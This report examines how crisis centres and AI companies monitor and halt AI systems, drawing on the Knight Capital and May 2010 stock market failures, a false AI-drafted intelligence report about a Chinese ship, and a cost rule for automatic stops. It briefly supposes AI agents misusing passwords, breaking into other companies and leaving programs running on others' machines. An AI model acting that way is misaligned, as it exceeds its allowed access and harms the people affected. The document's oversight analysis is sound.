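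A government that wanted to monitor AI agents would have to choose where the filtering happens. If it had asked Anthropic for every transcript with signs of internet access, it would have received 9.2 million. If it had asked only for confirmed incidents, it would have received three in July and learned of the fourth later. Officials could read only the short list, but they would then depend on the company's own search. Anthropic's agreement with METR reduces this dependence. It gives METR's investigators access to staff and to transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, so they can look for themselves, much as Napoleon's officers did.

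## Can software relieve the centre?

AI might flood a crisis centre with reports, but it might also relieve the centre by reading them. Software can sort and summarise reports before the people at the top see them, which reduces their load. It can also act without waiting for approval, for example by stopping a machine, which shortens the decision cycle. Automated summaries are still new to crisis centres, but stock markets have halted trading automatically since the late 1980s.

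### What emergency managers need and what they can buy

Local emergency management agencies in the United States have few people to read incoming information. More than half have at most one full-time employee, according to *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026). The study, for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, drew on workshops and interviews with 49 people. The emergency managers named situational awareness, an accurate understanding of what is happening, as their top challenge. They hoped AI could combine scattered information and take over some paperwork, but they doubted its accuracy and worried that it would weaken human judgement and oversight.

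Software can summarise only the information it receives. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the trouble to separate systems that don't exchange data. The study, written for the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes ways to store, share and trace data, but doesn't cover the AI software that would reason about the data or the programs that staff would use.

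In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a RAND study, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) counted 1,179 AI products that 717 companies sell for emergency management. Just over half support disaster response, but few help several organisations coordinate, which is much of a crisis centre's job. Most handle a small part of a task, so an agency would have to combine several, which would be difficult with only one employee.

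Most of the products also need a continuous internet connection. When Hurricane Maria knocked out nearly all of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites, software like this could have failed just as FEMA was trying to find out what had happened.

None of these studies measured whether AI helped a crisis centre in a real emergency. In the laboratory's programme, practitioners brainstormed about future tools during three exercises in 2025. Jensen and colleagues found that customers in several places or countries were using most of the products, but did not observe how well the products performed. They call for research on whether language models can do emergency management tasks effectively.

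The armed forces have better evidence that software saves staff time. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to select targets faster. Twenty people did work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The comparison measures how much work they completed, not how often they were right.

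A US strike in February 2026 hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The military had listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst recorded changes there in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and others who blame people rather than AI. They may well be right, but the case still shows that faster software only produces a wrong target sooner if the correction never reaches the database.

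### How a fluent summary hides doubt

In the flooded county, three rounds of editing turned an engineer's uncertain report of seepage into "walls holding". A language model can remove the same kind of doubt from a thousand reports in minutes, and its summary will read smoothly whether the evidence was strong or weak. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, counts assessing confidence and bringing out disagreement among the central tasks of an intelligence analyst, so a summary that omits them leaves out much of the analyst's work.

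Models also tend to guess when they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, gives one explanation. Most tests of AI models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.2 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". In a crisis centre, a wrong answer about whether a bridge is open can be much worse than no answer. FEMA's lifelines board has a colour for "unknown", and an AI-generated summary needs an equivalent.

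Staff could catch more of the mistakes if they kept checking, but many people check less over time. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people spent less and less time checking a language model's answers, and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Tired officers with a long backlog would probably be at least as tempted to rely on the model.

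A centre could have someone compare a random sample of reports with the summary. If the software misrepresents 2 per cent of a thousand reports, a person who checks fifty has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. At two minutes a report, checking fifty takes an hour and 40 minutes, while checking all thousand would take more than 33 hours. A sample would probably reveal that a program often makes mistakes, but any particular report, such as the one about the river wall, has only a 5 per cent chance of being checked.

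Software might do more good if it looked for contradictions. On the day Hurricane Katrina struck, the federal centre had several reports of a broken levee while its staff wrote that the levees were intact. A program that placed those reports next to the staff's draft could have helped, even if it couldn't determine which was right. It would have needed access to every desk's messages, and the centre's director didn't have that access.

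### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and the military nearly acted on it, according to four people who spoke to CNN. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

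An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which apparently made the claim look like the product of ordinary analysis.

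The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials did not look more closely at the report until shortly before the operation, when they discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding.

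One anonymous source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and, in that person's judgement, had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. Three senators asked for inspectors general to have full access to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released did not independently establish what had happened.

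Intelligence agencies have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. In 2026, however, AI let one analyst produce a convincing report with less of the work that might have exposed the error.

The leaders in this case had a clear, prompt report and no backlog, but the report was wrong and nothing in it showed how weak the evidence was. Washington's officials trusted a false situation report during Katrina partly because of its format, and here too the format made a guess look authoritative. A simple rule would require the first page to state which claims come from AI and whether a person has checked them against the original intelligence. Schuler reports that the American armed forces and intelligence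 agencies have no single standard for verifying such claims. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Preparing to board took long enough for officials to recheck the information. If the military had pre-authorised a boarding whenever a report mentioned nuclear components, nobody would have had that chance. A system that acts without waiting for approval from the top therefore needs to be limited to steps that do little harm when the information is wrong.

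### Two failures on the stock market

Stock exchanges had to deal with trading at machine speed long before AI agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest.

According to a joint investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm had started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Futures are agreements to buy or sell later at a fixed price, and these tracked the value of 500 large American companies. The program set its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster.

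At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. They might have recovered anyway, but no committee could have met in time to order the pause. The pause didn't cover individual shares, some of which kept falling until they sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

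Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no such control when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed a new program on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held old code, which was activated by an instruction meant for the new program. The old code kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. In 45 minutes it made more than four million trades, which cost Knight over $460 million.

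The SEC found that an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading began, but nobody had designed these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading started, a faster chain of command would have carried out the wrong repair sooner, because the engineers misjudged the cause. They removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running the old code too.

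The account that collected the stray trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. A control that stopped trading at the limit would have worked even if nobody knew what was causing the trades.

### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breakers stop trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. They did not stop the whole market in May 2010, because they required a fall of at least 10 per cent. Regulators later lowered the thresholds, which now depend on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

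| Fall since the previous day's close | What happens to US share trading |
|---|---|
| 7% | Stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Stops for the rest of the day |

The 15-minute stops apply only before 3:25 p.m., since the market closes at four. Individual shares have their own limits. For the largest companies, these are usually 5 per cent above or below the share's average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

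The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Regulators had already decided how far prices should fall before a stop, so nobody had to debate it on the day. The trigger is a number that everyone can see, and the stop ends automatically. An AI company would find it harder to choose a trigger, because an agent may use a password to do its task or to break in.

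### Who gives the halt order?

The central control that OpenAI announced in November 2026 can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but somebody has to give the order first. The company's targets are half an hour to raise an alarm and another half-hour to check it. If staff use all of that time, the stop itself takes up about 1 per cent of the total. At Knight's average rate of loss, 35 seconds would cost about $6 million and the full hour more than $600 million. The half-hour targets are upper limits, and the staff on call could give the order within a minute of an obvious emergency. But if they're asleep, busy with another alarm or afraid of stopping an expensive experiment by mistake, they will give it late.

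OpenAI could save most of the hour by having the monitoring system issue the order automatically in defined cases, as the Chicago exchange's control did. But stopping a model's output does not cancel a stolen password, and it may not end a program that an agent has already started on someone else's computer. People would still have to find and repair the damage.

### A rule for stopping without asking

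Whoever writes the instructions for an automatic stop has to choose how likely the danger must be. A simple rule is to stop if

probability of real danger × harm avoided > probability of a false alarm × cost of stopping

The harm avoided is what remains after subtracting the cost of the stop itself. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent is breaking into another company, stopping it would avoid $600,000 of harm, and a needless stop would cost $50,000 in lost work, the two sides are

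10% × $600,000 = $60,000

90% × $50,000 = $45,000

The agent should therefore be stopped even though nine alarms in ten are false, because with these costs stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 7.7 per cent. If the stop were a short pause that cost only $1,000, a chance of 0.2 per cent would be enough. A cheap pause can therefore be worthwhile even when the alarm is far too unreliable to justify a full shutdown.

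The rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but staff may also be able to check the alarm first. Stopping at once gains $15,000 on average, the difference between the rule's two sides. Suppose the damage would build up steadily over an hour. A reliable 20-minute check lets a third of the damage happen if the danger is real, but avoids all needless stops. It gains 10 per cent of the remaining $400,000 of damage, or $40,000 on average. Checking is better than stopping at once as long as it takes less than 45 minutes.

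With faster damage, less time is available to check.

| Time the damage takes to build up | Longest check worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 7 minutes 30 seconds |
| 1 minute | 45 seconds |

Staff have time to investigate a slow theft, but an automatic stop is better when the damage takes a minute. OpenAI's half-hour for checking would suit an incident like the example if the damage took at least 40 minutes to build up.

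### Where the rule fails

The rule works badly for steps that nobody can undo, such as an attack on a ship. Giving the mistake more weight helps only if somebody can estimate the harm, and if the estimate is wrong, nobody can reverse the step. It is safer to pre-authorise only reversible steps, such as stopping a research test that can restart the next morning, and leave the others to people, even if they sometimes decide too late.

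The probability may also be little better than a guess. If the chance of real danger in the example is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $30,000 from continuing and $47,500 from stopping, so the agent should continue. At 20 per cent, the figures are $120,000 and $40,000, and the agent should stop. After thousands of similar alarms, staff could count how many were real, but they have no such record for a new kind of incident. Two careful people could then choose opposite actions from the same evidence.

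Finally, many stops at once can do more harm than the same stops would do separately. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January the breaker closed the market within half an hour of opening. Many observers thought that traders had pushed prices towards the limit by hurrying to sell before trading stopped. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days.

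Trading halts can also spread confusion between markets. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and share funds nearly 1,300 times. When the shares a fund held weren't trading, people had trouble valuing the fund, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

The same could happen if fifty hospitals used one AI service to assign beds and a false alarm stopped it everywhere. If only one hospital lost the service, it could send patients to its neighbours, so the stoppage might cost $50,000. If all fifty lost it, the neighbours would have the same problem. Someone with a view of the whole region would have to decide how many hospitals may stop the service at the same time, and could set that limit in advance.

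### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a more general objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The people then get the hardest cases but lose the routine work that kept them in practice. They are also supposed to watch the machine, although people find it hard to concentrate for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes.

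A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* found some evidence of this loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found potentially dangerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before AI was introduced, but in 22 per cent of those they later examined without it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

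For a crisis centre, the loss could cancel the whole benefit. Suppose a duty officer receives nine matters an hour, six of them easy ones that take four minutes each and three hard ones that take ten. Software takes over the easy ones. The queueing formula gives roughly these results:

| | Matters an hour | Work on each | Average time, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 9 | 6 minutes on average | 60 minutes |
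| Software settles the easy matters | 3 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| The officer is also out of practice | 3 | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |

In the last row, the software handles two thirds of the matters, but people with hard problems still wait longer than they would with an officer who is in practice.

One reply is that an overloaded officer also handles hard cases poorly. The inspector in Manchester had too many tasks, and more practice would not have let him make several telephone calls at once. Another is that people have more time to respond to an automatic stop than to an autopilot switching itself off. The crew must fly the aircraft immediately, whereas a paused experiment can wait while staff work out what happened. This second reply is weaker for a hospital or a power grid, where the stop itself causes a new emergency.

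Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by taking manual control for a short time in each shift, or train on simulators where that isn't possible. She also warned that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to take over. The duty officer's software saves 24 minutes of work an hour, or four hours in a ten-hour shift. An hour of practice on hard cases would use up a quarter of that saving.
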